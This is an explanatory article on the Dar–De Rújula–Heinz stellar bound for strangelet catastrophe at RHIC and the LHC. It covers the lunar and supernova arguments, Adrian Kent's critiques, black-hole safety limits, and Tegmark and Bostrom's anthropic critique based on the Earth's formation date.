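# The Dar–De Rújula–Heinz bound on collider catastrophe and its anthropic critique

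## The strangelet fear at RHIC and the evidence of the Moon

The Dar–De Rújula–Heinz bound is an upper limit on the probability that a particle collider would create a form of matter able to destroy the Earth. Arnon Dar, Álvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz derived it in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999) for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which was about to start work at Brookhaven National Laboratory. They reasoned that cosmic rays (fast atomic nuclei crossing space) also collide with one another. If such collisions were dangerous, stars would explode more often than astronomers observe. In 2005 the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom objected to bounds that rest on our own survival. Nobody can observe having been destroyed, so the Earth's continued existence is poor evidence that such destruction is rare. They proposed a different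 bound meant to avoid that bias.

### The machine and the alarm

RHIC sent two beams of gold nuclei in opposite directions around a 3.8-kilometre ring and collided them head-on. Each nucleus holds 79 protons and 118 neutrons, and each of these particles carried 100 billion electronvolts (100 GeV) of energy. The aim was to briefly produce a quark-gluon plasma, a state in which quarks, the constituents of protons and neutrons, move almost freely. This state last existed just after the Big Bang. Dar and colleagues expected about 2 × 10¹⁰ gold–gold collisions a year at the planned intensity. Ten years of running would give 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, the number used to calculate most of the risk figures that follow.

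The alarm began in the letters page of *Scientific American*. The magazine had described RHIC in March 1999, and many worried readers wrote in, as Wong recalls in *The Safety of Strangelets*. In the July issue a reader, Walter Wagner, asked whether the collider might make a miniature black hole. Frank Wilczek, a theorist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, answered that black holes were out of the question, but mentioned "a speculative but quite respectable possibility" that RHIC would make strangelets. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter made of up, down and strange quarks in roughly equal numbers. Wilczek said one might convert the matter around it, like the fictional "ice-9", but called that outcome implausible. Smith (1999), in *Dangerous Ion Colliding Experiment?*, copied the exchange to a physics mailing list. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, notes the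 irony that Wilczek, in trying to calm one fear, seems to have started another.

On 18 July the London *Sunday Times* ran the headline "Big Bang Machine Could Destroy Earth". According to *First RHIC End-of-Run Party* (1999), an issue of Brookhaven National Laboratory's staff bulletin, the phones rang around the clock. The laboratory's director, John Marburger, had already begun assembling a committee of outside physicists, including Wilczek. The committee's safety report, first issued in 1999 and revised in 2000, became Jaffe, Busza and colleagues' *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (the Brookhaven review).

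Both the fear and the standard answer to it predate the RHIC debate. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, reprints a one-page memo from 1979 about the Bevalac, an accelerator at Berkeley that some thought might create a growing lump of superdense matter. The memo made two main arguments that reappeared almost unchanged twenty years later: positively charged matter would repel nuclei and so could not grow, and cosmic rays had struck the Moon for billions of years without converting it.

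### From one strangelet to the whole planet

Ordinary nuclei contain only up and down quarks. No two identical quarks can occupy the same state, so quarks packed tightly together have to fill higher and higher energy levels. A third kind of quark would have its own low levels to fill. The strange quark is heavier than the other two, so making one takes energy, but Arnold Bodmer in 1971 and Edward Witten in 1984 suggested that using these low levels might save more energy than the extra mass requires. Strange matter would then be more stable than iron. The existence of ordinary nuclei does not refute this, because a nucleus could turn into a strangelet only if many of its quarks became strange at once.

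The disaster requires a *dangerous* strangelet, one with negative charge that lives long enough to come to rest in matter and grows by absorbing nuclei. In the scenario Dar and colleagues describe, the strangelet leaves the detector and stops in the surrounding iron or concrete. Its negative charge attracts a positive nucleus, which it absorbs. That makes it positive until it captures electrons or emits positrons, turns negative again and attracts the next nucleus. At about 0.3 billionths of a gram it becomes too heavy for the bonds between molecules to support, and it sinks to the centre of the Earth. Past about 1.5 billionths of a gram it is larger than an atom, and its charge no longer matters because gravity and the thermal motion of the surrounding atoms can keep supplying it with matter. The end state would be a ball of strange matter with the mass of the Earth and a radius of some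 100 metres, and the energy released could make the process resemble a supernova.

Jaffe and colleagues list four conditions for this to happen. Strange matter must be stable in bulk. Pieces small enough to come out of a nuclear collision must survive for at least about a ten-millionth of a second, the time needed to stop. The preferred charge must be negative, and a heavy-ion collision must be able to make such a piece. Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist and the main critic of both safety papers, adds in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that the strangelet must survive the collisions that slow it and then keep growing. He thinks these last two conditions would be plausible if the rest held, so they add little protection. Growth might stall, for instance at some stable size with positive charge, but Jaffe and colleagues concede that nobody knows the theory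 well enough to count on it.

A positive strangelet would be harmless on Earth. It would gather electrons and behave like the nucleus of an odd heavy atom, and its charge would repel other nuclei. For a strangelet of charge 6 at room temperature, Jaffe and colleagues put the rate of fusion with hydrogen at about 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ per second. However, Kent (2000) points out in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that the pressure inside the Sun would overcome this repulsion, so spacecraft should not carry contaminated laboratory material there.

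### Theory and earlier accelerators

Theorists had several reasons to expect no danger, the first of which concerns charge. A lump with equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks would be neutral. Strange quarks are heavier than the other two, so there should be slightly fewer of them, which leaves a small positive charge. Stronger forces between quarks could make the charge negative, but they also tend to make the lump fall apart. Jaffe and colleagues therefore call negatively charged strange matter extremely unlikely, though not impossible.

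Madsen (2000), in *Intermediate mass strangelets are positively charged*, then found an obstacle even for that unlikely case. Strange quarks are scarcer near the surface of a lump, which removes negative charge. For one plausible strength of the force between quarks, every stable strangelet with between about 10² and 10¹⁸ protons' worth of matter is positively charged. A small negative strangelet would have to grow through that range, and electrical repulsion would stop it. Wong reported that this should erase any remaining doubts. The argument is strong, but it relies on a simplified model of quark confinement and a first-order approximation, and the exact range depends on technical choices in the calculation.

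Producing a strangelet looks harder still. Strangelets are cold and the collision is extremely hot, so physicists have compared the task to making an ice cube in a furnace. One thermal model treats the debris as a gas in equilibrium and fits the particle counts from earlier experiments well. For a sample strangelet with a charge of +2 and a baryon number of 20 (as much matter as 20 protons and neutrons), it gives about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ strangelets per central (nearly head-on) collision at the lower energy of the Alternating Gradient Synchrotron (AGS), Brookhaven's older accelerator. Jaffe and colleagues expect fewer at RHIC's energy, and far fewer with negative charge. A second model, in which particles that happen to fly close together stick, gives one strangelet of charge −1 in about 10⁴⁶ collisions.

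Earlier accelerators had also run without incident. CERN's NA50 experiment had fired lead nuclei at a lead target so often that RHIC would have needed a century to match the number of collisions. NA50's collisions had less energy, about 17 GeV per pair of colliding nucleons against RHIC's 200. Even if the energy made no difference, a record only ten times longer than RHIC's planned programme could not show that the risk was much below one in ten. Direct searches have a similar weakness. Van Buren's *Negatively Charged Strangelet Search using the E864 Spectrometer at the AGS* reported no negative strangelets in about 14 billion central collisions of gold with platinum. *Search for Strange Quark Matter Produced in Relativistic Heavy Ion Collisions*, by Armstrong, Barish and colleagues, gives the experiment's final results, which cover about 30 billion collisions and also show none. These results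 limit production to roughly one strangelet per hundred million central collisions, a rate at which RHIC could still have made hundreds.

This reassurance came mostly from theory, and Dar and colleagues did not want to rely on theory alone. They also expected that strangelets, if they exist, are positive and that RHIC would not make them. But they wrote that the forces between quarks are too poorly understood for anyone to settle the matter by calculation. The Brookhaven committee took the opposite view, arguing that for a catastrophe to happen, several independent arguments would all have to fail, each by many orders of magnitude. Kent explains why that may not be enough. Physicists can ignore an idea with a one per cent chance of being right in everyday research, but when the planet is at stake, even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarming. A yield of 10⁻⁴⁶ is less reassuring than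 it seems, because the chance that the model is wrong must be vastly larger.

### Counting collisions on the Moon

The alternative is to look for a natural process that repeats the conditions of the experiment. Let *p* be the unknown chance that one collision makes a dangerous strangelet, and suppose *N* comparable collisions have happened somewhere we can observe. The expected number of dangerous strangelets is then *Np*, and the chance that none appeared is e^(−*Np*). If no disaster followed, *p* is unlikely to be much greater than 1/*N*. RHIC would make 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, so its total risk is at most about 2 × 10¹¹ divided by *N*.

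The result is a risk bound, the largest probability of catastrophe consistent with the evidence. It is not an estimate of the actual probability, which, as Kent stresses, may well be exactly zero. The bound depends both on observations and on assumptions about which natural collisions resemble those in the collider and what would have happened to a strangelet afterwards.

The Moon seems well suited to the purpose. It has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays strike its surface directly, and its soil contains iron, so some of those collisions involve two fairly heavy nuclei. Whether anyone would have survived its destruction to observe it is a separate difficulty. Jaffe and colleagues estimated the number of impacts over five billion years in four ways. Because the lunar target is at rest, a cosmic ray needs about 20,000 GeV per nucleon to match a RHIC collision, compared with about 10 to match one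 at the AGS. Nuclei as heavy as gold are also rare. The review counts every nucleus with more than 70 protons as "gold", puts their abundance at one for every 100,000 iron nuclei, and extrapolates their numbers at high energies from measurements at low energies.

| Collision on the Moon | Energy matched | Number in 5 billion years | After allowance for break-up | Limit on risk over RHIC's life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
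| Iron on iron | AGS | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Iron on iron | RHIC | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| "Gold" on iron | AGS | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| "Gold" on iron | RHIC | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | none useful |

The allowance for break-up is needed because a fast strangelet would shatter against nuclei in the soil. Jaffe and colleagues assumed that strangelets emerge at a range of speeds and that a few are slow enough to survive. They tried four versions of the speed distribution and divided every count by a million, slightly more than the worst of the four required.

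The first row gives the strongest limit but depends on the strongest assumptions, that iron produces strangelets as readily as gold and that collisions at AGS energies produce them at least as readily as collisions at RHIC energies. The second row drops the assumption about energy, which weakens the limit by a factor of 500,000. The third no longer assumes that iron can stand in for gold in the cosmic ray, but it returns to the lower energy. The fourth is closest to conditions at RHIC but gives no useful limit, and its target is still iron. Jaffe and colleagues take the first row most seriously because the known production models favour low energies. Kent replies that if only gold striking gold makes strangelets in significant numbers, all four limits fail, whatever the spread of speeds.

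In a note added in 2015, Kent observes that the review obtained the limit at the end of each row of the table by setting the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon to one. If the expected number is one, the chance of there being none is e⁻¹, or 37%, so the Moon's survival is quite compatible with a risk at the stated limit. To exclude a risk with the usual 95% confidence, the expected number must be three, which triples every limit.

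This is easy to miss, and Kent offers a guess about how the committee missed it. On the second row's assumptions, if disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, the Moon would have been exposed to about 100,000 dangerous strangelets, and its survival would be extremely unlikely. But a risk of one in 100,000 at RHIC corresponds to only one expected dangerous strangelet on the Moon, so its survival would be unremarkable.

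### Central production

Dar and colleagues made their own lunar estimate for collisions between lead nuclei and found a risk of about one in a thousand over five years of running. They raised the lunar argument to show what was wrong with it, though later summaries sometimes present it as the basis of their paper.

The difficulty is that the debris moves differently in the two cases. At RHIC two nuclei of equal energy meet head-on, so the centre of mass of the collision is at rest in the laboratory. On the Moon a fast nucleus hits one at rest, and the centre of mass moves into the ground at nearly the speed of light. Suppose that strangelets arise only by central production, meaning that they form nearly at rest relative to the centre of mass. ("Central" here refers to the speed of the product, whereas a "central collision" is one in which the nuclei meet squarely.) A strangelet made at RHIC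 would then start out slow, while one made on the Moon would start out at nearly the speed of light.

Whether a strangelet survives a collision with a nucleus depends on its speed. A nucleus is held together by roughly 7 million electronvolts (MeV) per nucleon, and a strangelet should not be bound much more tightly. Dar and colleagues estimate that either has a fair chance of surviving a collision with another nucleus if its kinetic energy is below about 5 MeV per nucleon, which corresponds to a critical speed of a tenth of the speed of light. A charged strangelet slower than this would stop within about a gram of material per square centimetre, or little more than a millimetre of iron.

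Jaffe and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a strangelet comes to rest intact in lunar soil. For a typical dangerous strangelet, with a baryon number of 20 and a charge of −1, the chance is about one in six at the critical speed, but about 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ at the speed of the centre of mass in a RHIC-like collision on the Moon. No number of cosmic rays can make up for so small a chance, so every limit in the table disappears. The same reasoning would explain why NA50, which also used a target at rest, ran without incident. It also weakens a later search at RHIC. Abelev, Aggarwal and colleagues, in *Strangelet Search at the BNL Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider*, found no strangelet in 61 million central collisions, but their detectors stood 18 metres down the beam line and recorded only fast particles.

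Hardly anyone believes in strictly central production. Dar and colleagues call it completely contrary to expectation, since the fast-moving remnants of the two nuclei hold most of the matter from which a strangelet could form. Jaffe and colleagues find the idea impossible to justify and add, correctly, that a loophole in the lunar argument does not make a disaster more likely. But the lunar argument was supposed to hold even if the theory of strangelets was wrong, and it depends on that theory for the speed at which they emerge. A better counterpart would be a natural collision whose products also start out slow. This happens when two cosmic rays of nearly equal energy meet head-on in interstellar space, and Dar and colleagues based the stellar bound on such collisions.

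## The evidence of distant stars

Head-on collisions between heavy cosmic rays are extremely rare in any one place, but galaxies are large and about ten billion years old. Dar and colleagues calculated how many dangerous strangelets these collisions would have produced, how many stars would have swept one up, and how often astronomers would see a star destroyed as a result.

### Counting collisions between cosmic rays

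The calculation uses pessimistic assumptions throughout. Strangelets arise only by central production, only when both nuclei are about as heavy as lead or gold, and only above RHIC's energy of 20 TeV (20 trillion electronvolts) per nucleus. A collision counts only if its centre of mass moves more slowly than the critical speed *v*, a tenth of the speed of light. The number of slow strangelets produced per cubic centimetre per second is then

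*R* = 2*c* × *p* × *σ* × *f* × ∫ d*E*₁ ∫ d*E*₂ *n*(*E*₁) *n*(*E*₂)

Here *n*(*E*) is the number of lead nuclei per cubic centimetre at each energy, and the double integral counts the possible pairs. *E*₁ runs from 20 TeV upwards, and *E*₂ must lie within 10% of *E*₁. The two nuclei approach each other at 2*c*, measured in the galaxy's rest frame. The target area one nucleus presents to another is *σ*, or 6.5 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. The fraction of pairs that meet nearly head-on is *f*, which Dar and colleagues take to be 4*v*², or 4%. The chance that such a collision makes a slow, dangerous strangelet is *p*.

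Nobody had directly measured the number of lead nuclei at these energies, so Dar and colleagues multiplied the measured number of iron nuclei by 3 × 10⁻⁵, the ratio of lead-like nuclei to iron at lower energies. They considered this safe because heavy elements become relatively more common as the energy rises. The result is *n*(*E*) ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻²⁰ *E*^(−2.6) per TeV, with *E* in TeV.

The double integral comes to about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁵, and the other factors bring *R* to about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁹ *p*. Ten billion years is 3 × 10¹⁷ seconds, so each cubic centimetre of the galaxy should by now hold about 10⁻⁴¹ *p* strangelets. Even if every suitable collision made a strangelet, there would be only one in a cube with sides three times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

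The strangelets would also stay roughly where they formed. The galaxy's magnetic field would confine a strangelet with charge −1 and a baryon number of 20 to a region of about 20 million kilometres, and collisions with hydrogen would bring it to rest in about five million years. The estimate assumes that cosmic rays were never more intense than today. They were probably more intense when galaxies were young, which would have made strangelets more numerous.

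### From strangelets to exploding stars

Interstellar gas has about one atom per cubic centimetre, so the gas that forms a star like the Sun once filled about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres. Any strangelets in the gas would collapse with it, so a new star would contain 10⁵⁷ × 10⁻⁴¹ *p* = 10¹⁶ *p* strangelets on average. A typical galaxy has 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars. If it formed them over 10¹⁰ years, it makes about 2.5 stars a year and should lose about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ *p* stars a year to strangelets.

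Converting a star like the Sun into strange matter would release about 10⁵³ ergs, roughly a hundred times the energy a supernova puts into light and motion. Astronomers see fewer than five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. Dar and colleagues judged that a new kind of explosion could not add half that number without conflicting with what is known about supernovae. So 2.5 × 10¹⁶ *p* must be less than 2.5 per thousand years, which gives *p* < 10⁻¹⁹. Over RHIC's planned 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, the risk is below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million.

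This limit avoids the statistical weakness of the lunar ones, which relied on the survival of a single body. At *p* = 10⁻¹⁹, one new star in a thousand would contain a dangerous strangelet, and astronomers can look for the resulting explosions in many galaxies. The allowance of one half is a matter of judgement, but the limit would only double if every known supernova were a star turning strange. Kent points out that the bound also covers positively charged strangelets, since they could grow inside a star.

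Dar and colleagues summed up their result by writing that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". That is wrong, as Kent told them in January 2000. If RHIC made dangerous strangelets at the highest rate the bound allows, 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, the expected number after 500 million years would be one. The chance of at least one by then would be 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%, so disaster would be more likely than not. The bound shows only that disaster would be unlikely early in such a run.

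### If stars change slowly

Dar and colleagues argue that even if a strangelet consumed a star too slowly for anyone to notice an explosion, the star would still shine brightly enough to be noticed. They estimate from the density and temperature at the centre of the Sun that the whole process would take about 130 years, but they do not rely on this figure. If it took less than about 300 years, a single converting star would outshine its entire galaxy, and the supernova argument would still apply.

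If the conversion took longer, many stars would be converting at once, each shining steadily. Their combined light must not exceed that of the galaxy's ordinary stars, about 10⁴³ ergs per second. The limit is weakest when the energy is spread over the longest time. Dar and colleagues used ten billion years, because by then the Sun will have swallowed the Earth anyway. Dividing 10⁵³ ergs by that time, multiplying by the number of stars and comparing the result with the galaxy's light shows that at most about one star in a thousand can contain a strangelet. This again gives *p* < 10⁻¹⁹.

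That calculation assumes that a star converts at least as quickly as the Earth would. This is plausible for the first Earth-mass of material, because the centre of a star is hotter and denser, but a star contains far more material. If matter reached the strangelet's surface at the same rate in both, the conversion time would grow with the cube root of the mass, and a star would take roughly a hundred times as long as the Earth. If the Earth took ten billion years to convert, a star would then glow a hundred times more faintly. This weakens the limit to *p* < 10⁻¹⁷, or a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁶ over ten years. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz call this case "most unnaturally pessimistic".

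This argument would fail if strange matter were stable only up to about the mass of the Earth, because every star could then contain an Earth-sized strange core that would be hard to detect. Dar and colleagues answer that the constants of the theory would have to take the right values to about one part in 10⁴⁹. Their answer rests on plausibility rather than observation, but this exception would require an enormous coincidence.

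### Harmless in space, deadly on Earth

A more serious problem is that a strangelet in space must survive for millions of years before it ends up in a star. At RHIC it would need to last only the 10⁻⁷ seconds or so it takes to stop, after which absorbing nuclei could make it larger and more stable. If dangerous strangelets live longer than 10⁻⁷ seconds but far less than millions of years, the stellar bound fails completely, because those in space would decay before they could make a star explode, while one made on Earth could still destroy the planet.

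Jaffe and colleagues concede this in their revised review, and thank Kent and Walter Wagner, the *Scientific American* letter-writer, for correspondence on the subject. They consider such a lifetime unlikely. A strangelet breaks down by shedding protons, neutrons or alpha particles, and they estimate that for reasonable values this takes less than 10⁻⁸ seconds, with 10⁻⁷ near the upper limit. Collisions most easily make the smallest strangelets, which decay fastest. However, Jaffe and colleagues admit that the only studies of strangelet decay used "a rather primitive model".

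A short lifetime does not affect the lunar argument, because a slow strangelet on the Moon would have as much time to react as one at RHIC. To escape both limits, one must assume both a suitable lifetime and something that defeats the lunar argument, such as central production. Jaffe and colleagues call the lifetime scenario "highly contrived", but they accept that in the worst case there is "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger.

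Kent suggests two other ways strangelets might become harmless or break up in space. Interstellar gas is mostly hydrogen, whereas a strangelet at RHIC would meet heavier nuclei such as iron. Absorbing hydrogen might turn a strangelet into something harmless even if absorbing heavier nuclei made it grow. Alternatively, each absorption might cause a decay that kicks the strangelet in a random direction. Enough kicks could push it above the critical speed, after which it would break up in a later collision. Kent offers these as possibilities to rule out and gives no model in which either happens.

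Kent thinks the weakest point is the critical speed. The centre of mass must move slowly in all three directions, so the number of suitable collisions depends on the cube of that speed. If strangelets broke up above a hundredth of the speed of light instead of a tenth, the limit would be a thousand times weaker, or 2 × 10⁻⁵ over ten years. They would then have to break up at about a hundredth of the energy per nucleon that Dar and colleagues assumed. Strangelets that fragile would also be less likely to form in a hot collision.

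Jaffe and colleagues give these loopholes the same answer they gave the lunar one, that none of them makes a dangerous strangelet more likely. The case for safety therefore rests on theory again. They also argue that the stellar bound is far too cautious. It becomes 40,000 times stronger if lower-energy collisions, like those at the AGS, can also make strangelets, and gains another factor of 10¹⁰ if iron works nearly as well as gold. They put the resulting risk below about 10⁻²¹, although the two factors together would give an even smaller number. Neither factor helps if strangelets are short-lived, because those that decay in space will not reach a star, however many there are.

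### A harder case at the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was still under construction in 1999. It would collide lead nuclei at about 600 TeV each, 30 times RHIC's energy. Dar and colleagues repeated their calculation on the assumption that only collisions above this energy make dangerous strangelets. Because cosmic rays become scarce quickly at high energies, this assumption reduces the number of suitable natural collisions by a factor of 30^3.2, or 5.3 × 10⁴.

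For a similar number of collisions at the LHC, the limit on the risk over ten years rises to about one in a thousand. If stars convert at the slowest rate, the limit is one in ten. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz wrote that the LHC needed better limits, or arguments that relied more on the theory of nuclear collisions. They also noted that if iron made strangelets as readily as lead, the limit would improve by about 11 orders of magnitude.

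CERN's later safety report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), relied mainly on theory, supported by new data. It argued that strangelets were less likely at the LHC than at RHIC. Particle counts at RHIC, even for particles with three strange quarks, had closely matched the thermal model, which treats the debris as a gas in equilibrium. As the collision energy rises, the temperature of this gas levels off, but the original protons and neutrons spread over a wider range of speeds, leaving less matter in any one place to form a strangelet.

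In this model, each additional proton or neutron makes a nucleus about 300 times rarer. Ellis and colleagues calculated that the whole LHC programme had only about a 10⁻¹³ chance of making even one ordinary nucleus of ten nucleons this way. A strangelet of the same size should be rarer still. They also found support for the lunar argument in RHIC's collisions of copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size. The same model described the results, and the particles that emerged had a spread of speeds at least as broad as the Brookhaven review had assumed.

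These data make the theoretical case stronger than it was in 1999, because the model has since passed tests at RHIC's own energy. But the figure of 10⁻¹³ is only as reliable as the model, and no experiment has tested the model on strangelets. Ellis and colleagues cite the stellar bound as an independent argument, but note that it holds only if strangelets do not decay much faster than stars form. They do not recalculate the bound for the LHC.

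### Black holes and dense stars

The LHC also revived the fear of black holes. In some theories, extra dimensions of space make gravity much stronger at very short distances, so a proton collision could create a microscopic black hole. Physicists expect such a black hole to evaporate in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, examined what would happen if it did not evaporate.

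Cosmic rays would also make such black holes, but these would move at nearly the speed of light. Those with an electric charge would stop inside the Earth or the Sun, but neutral ones could pass through. Giddings and Mangano therefore considered white dwarfs, burnt-out stars with about the mass of the Sun and the size of the Earth. These are dense enough to stop even a neutral black hole, which would then consume the star.

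How quickly a black hole grows depends on the distance at which gravity returns to its ordinary strength. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would take longer than the Sun's remaining life to do any damage. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, white dwarfs should disappear within millions of years. The two ranges overlap, so in every case that could threaten the Earth, old white dwarfs should not exist. Yet astronomers know of several that are heavy enough for the argument to apply and have magnetic fields weak enough to let the cosmic rays in. One, WD1236-495, has 1.1 times the mass of the Sun and is at least about a billion years old.

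Giddings and Mangano chose the less favourable assumption at each uncertain step. They assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in a star, and that cosmic rays are mostly heavy nuclei, whose energy is shared among many nucleons. Neutron stars provide a second check. Their strong magnetic fields keep out many cosmic rays, but some neutron stars have a companion star that cosmic rays can strike instead, and a neutral black hole made there could fly on into the neutron star. This argument is less secure because it depends on a reasonable share of the cosmic rays being protons.

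The black hole argument is stronger than the stellar bound in one important way, because before a black hole can do any harm it must draw in matter from far beyond its surface, where well-tested physics describes what happens. The growth of a strangelet depends on nuclear forces that nobody can calculate reliably. The method does not solve the strangelet problem, since a fast strangelet would break up in a white dwarf just as it would on the Moon.

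### The record up to 2026

RHIC made its last collisions on 6 February 2026, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026). The radio station WSHU (2026) reports more than 300 trillion collisions of all kinds. The 1999 calculations apply only to full-energy collisions between gold nuclei, and the number of these can be worked out from the run table kept by Wolfram Fischer, chair of Brookhaven's Collider-Accelerator Department. Its entries for these collisions total about 199 inverse nanobarns, a measure of how many chances the nuclei had to collide. With the target area used above, this gives about 1.3 × 10¹² collisions, more than six times the number planned. The stellar bound for the actual programme is therefore about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ rather than 2 × 10⁻⁸.

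The LHC has run for years as well. In June 2026 ALICE, its heavy-ion experiment, reported that it had recorded about 53 billion lead collisions since 2022 (*53 Billion lead-ion Collisions in Run3*, 2026). Under the stellar bound for the LHC, that many collisions would carry a risk of at most about 3 × 10⁻⁴. According to CERN, each of the two largest detectors had received about 50 million billion particle collisions by the end of 2025. CERN Courier's *One last dance* (2026) reports that the total had grown by roughly a tenth when the machine closed for upgrades in June 2026.

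Searches at accelerators and among cosmic rays have found no strangelets. Ellis and colleagues quote a limit from the RHIC search of less than one strangelet per million central gold collisions, which would still allow tens of thousands of strangelets over the collider's planned life.

The machine's uneventful running is a stronger test. If none of 1.3 × 10¹² gold collisions set off a rapid disaster, *p* is below about 2 × 10⁻¹² with 95% confidence. This limit is still about 20 million times weaker than the one from the stars, and nobody would have survived to report a disaster.

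## Our own survival as evidence, and the date the Earth formed

RHIC's uneventful running is survival evidence because it shows only that the observers' own planet still exists. Life has lasted on Earth for nearly four billion years, which is a much longer record of the same kind. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, an extended version of a short paper in *Nature*, that this record gives a false sense of security. They considered exogenous catastrophes, whose frequency does not depend on human activity, such as a disaster set off by cosmic rays.

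The trouble is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave no observers. Suppose intelligent life needs several billion years to evolve. Anyone who looks back will then find several billion years without a fatal catastrophe, however common such catastrophes are. If they struck once per billion years on average, about one planet in a hundred would last 4.6 billion years, as the Earth has, and all observers would live on long-surviving planets.

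Tegmark and Bostrom also gave a more extreme example, in which a catastrophe sterilises a typical region of space every 10,000 years and the Earth has survived by luck, with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Lapi, Boco and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-empirical Estimates of the Cosmic Planet Formation Rate*, put the number of Earth-like planets in the observable universe at about 10²⁰, so the example works only if the whole universe is vastly larger than the part we can see.

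### Which evidence depends on our survival

The selection effect matters most for vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state. If it is not, a violent enough collision might start a bubble of the lower state, which would expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Hut and Rees (1983), in *How stable is our vacuum?*, asked whether an accelerator could do this. They noted that our past light cone, the region of space and time from which light could have reached us, had already survived some 100,000 cosmic-ray collisions at 10¹¹ GeV or more, about 500 million times the energy of a pair of nucleons at RHIC.

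Jaffe and colleagues updated the calculation for heavy nuclei and counted about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy. That would put the risk of vacuum decay over RHIC's planned life below 2 × 10⁻³⁶, or 2 × 10⁻²⁶ if only nuclei as heavy as gold can trigger it. But the only evidence for these limits is our own survival, because nobody can see a region that a bubble has destroyed before the bubble itself arrives with the light. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković 2007) criticised Hut and Rees for ignoring this.

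A newer theoretical argument does not depend on anyone's survival. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculates that starting vacuum decay would take roughly 1,000 overlapping Higgs bosons. The chance that a high-energy collision would produce them is exponentially small, comparable to the chance that the vacuum decays without a collision.

The Moon is a separate body, but it is close enough to the Earth that the same problem applies. Dar and colleagues expect conversion into strange matter to release several MeV per nucleon. As a rough estimate, at 5 MeV the Moon's 4.4 × 10⁴⁹ nucleons would release about 3.5 × 10³⁷ joules. Even if this energy escaped evenly over a billion years, the Earth would receive about 600 watts per square metre from the Moon, nearly half the strength of sunlight. Over a million years, it would receive more than 400 times the strength of sunlight.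 Neutrinos might carry some of the energy away harmlessly, but in most versions of the disaster nobody would survive to observe that the Moon had been destroyed.

The survival of other planets is only partly subject to observer selection. Tegmark and Bostrom point out that no planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter. Such an object would keep the planet's mass, so astronomers would notice its pull on the other planets. We could have survived to observe this, unless the same cause also struck the Earth or the collapsing planet threw out particles that could destroy its neighbours. However, Jaffe and colleagues note that cosmic rays hitting an atmosphere mostly meet light nuclei, which are unlikely to make strange matter, so planets with atmospheres are poor evidence about strangelets. Mercury is nearly the only planet on Tegmark and Bostrom's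 list without this problem.

Tegmark and Bostrom's critique barely affects the stellar bound, because we would survive a distant star turning strange. Barnes, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Life in the Cosmic Neighbourhood*, assume that a supernova wipes out all life on a planet within 0.3 parsecs, or about one light-year. A star turning strange would release a hundred times as much energy, which would extend this distance to about ten light-years. Only about a dozen of the galaxy's billions of stars are that close to us.

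### A limit from the Earth's formation date

Tegmark and Bostrom wanted a limit that would hold even for someone who gives our own survival no weight as evidence. They based it on the date the Earth formed, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If catastrophes were frequent, most civilisations would live on planets that formed much earlier than ours, because fewer regions of space would last long enough to produce late ones.

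Let *f*(*t*) be the distribution of formation dates for habitable planets, and let *τ* be the mean time between catastrophes in any one region. The chance that a region stays unharmed for a time *t* is e^(−*t*/*τ*). If observers take a further time *s* to evolve, the region must last for *t* + *s*, and the chance of that is e^(−*t*/*τ*) × e^(−*s*/*τ*). The second factor is the same for every formation date, so nobody needs to know how long evolution usually takes. Observers will find formation dates distributed in proportion to

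*f*(*t*) × e^(−*t*/*τ*)

A short *τ* shifts this distribution towards early dates. At *τ* = 1 billion years, for example, a planet that formed 5 billion years after the Big Bang would be about 60 times as likely to end up with observers as one that formed when the Earth did. Tegmark and Bostrom took *f*(*t*) from simulations that included the build-up of heavy elements and the effects of supernovae. They calculated that observers would find themselves on a planet that formed as late as the Earth did less than 5% of the time if *τ* is below 2.5 billion years, and less than 0.1% of the time if it is below 1.1 billion. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen no more than about once per billion years.

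In the *Nature* paper they applied this limit to strangelets and black holes as well as vacuum decay. Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, objected that nothing can destroy a planet before it forms. An asteroid passing through empty space does not harm a planet that forms there later. For catastrophes of this kind, the danger starts when the planet forms, and the planet's chance of surviving the next 4.6 billion years is the same whenever it forms. The factor e^(−*t*/*τ*) therefore drops out, so the Earth's late formation is not evidence about the risk.

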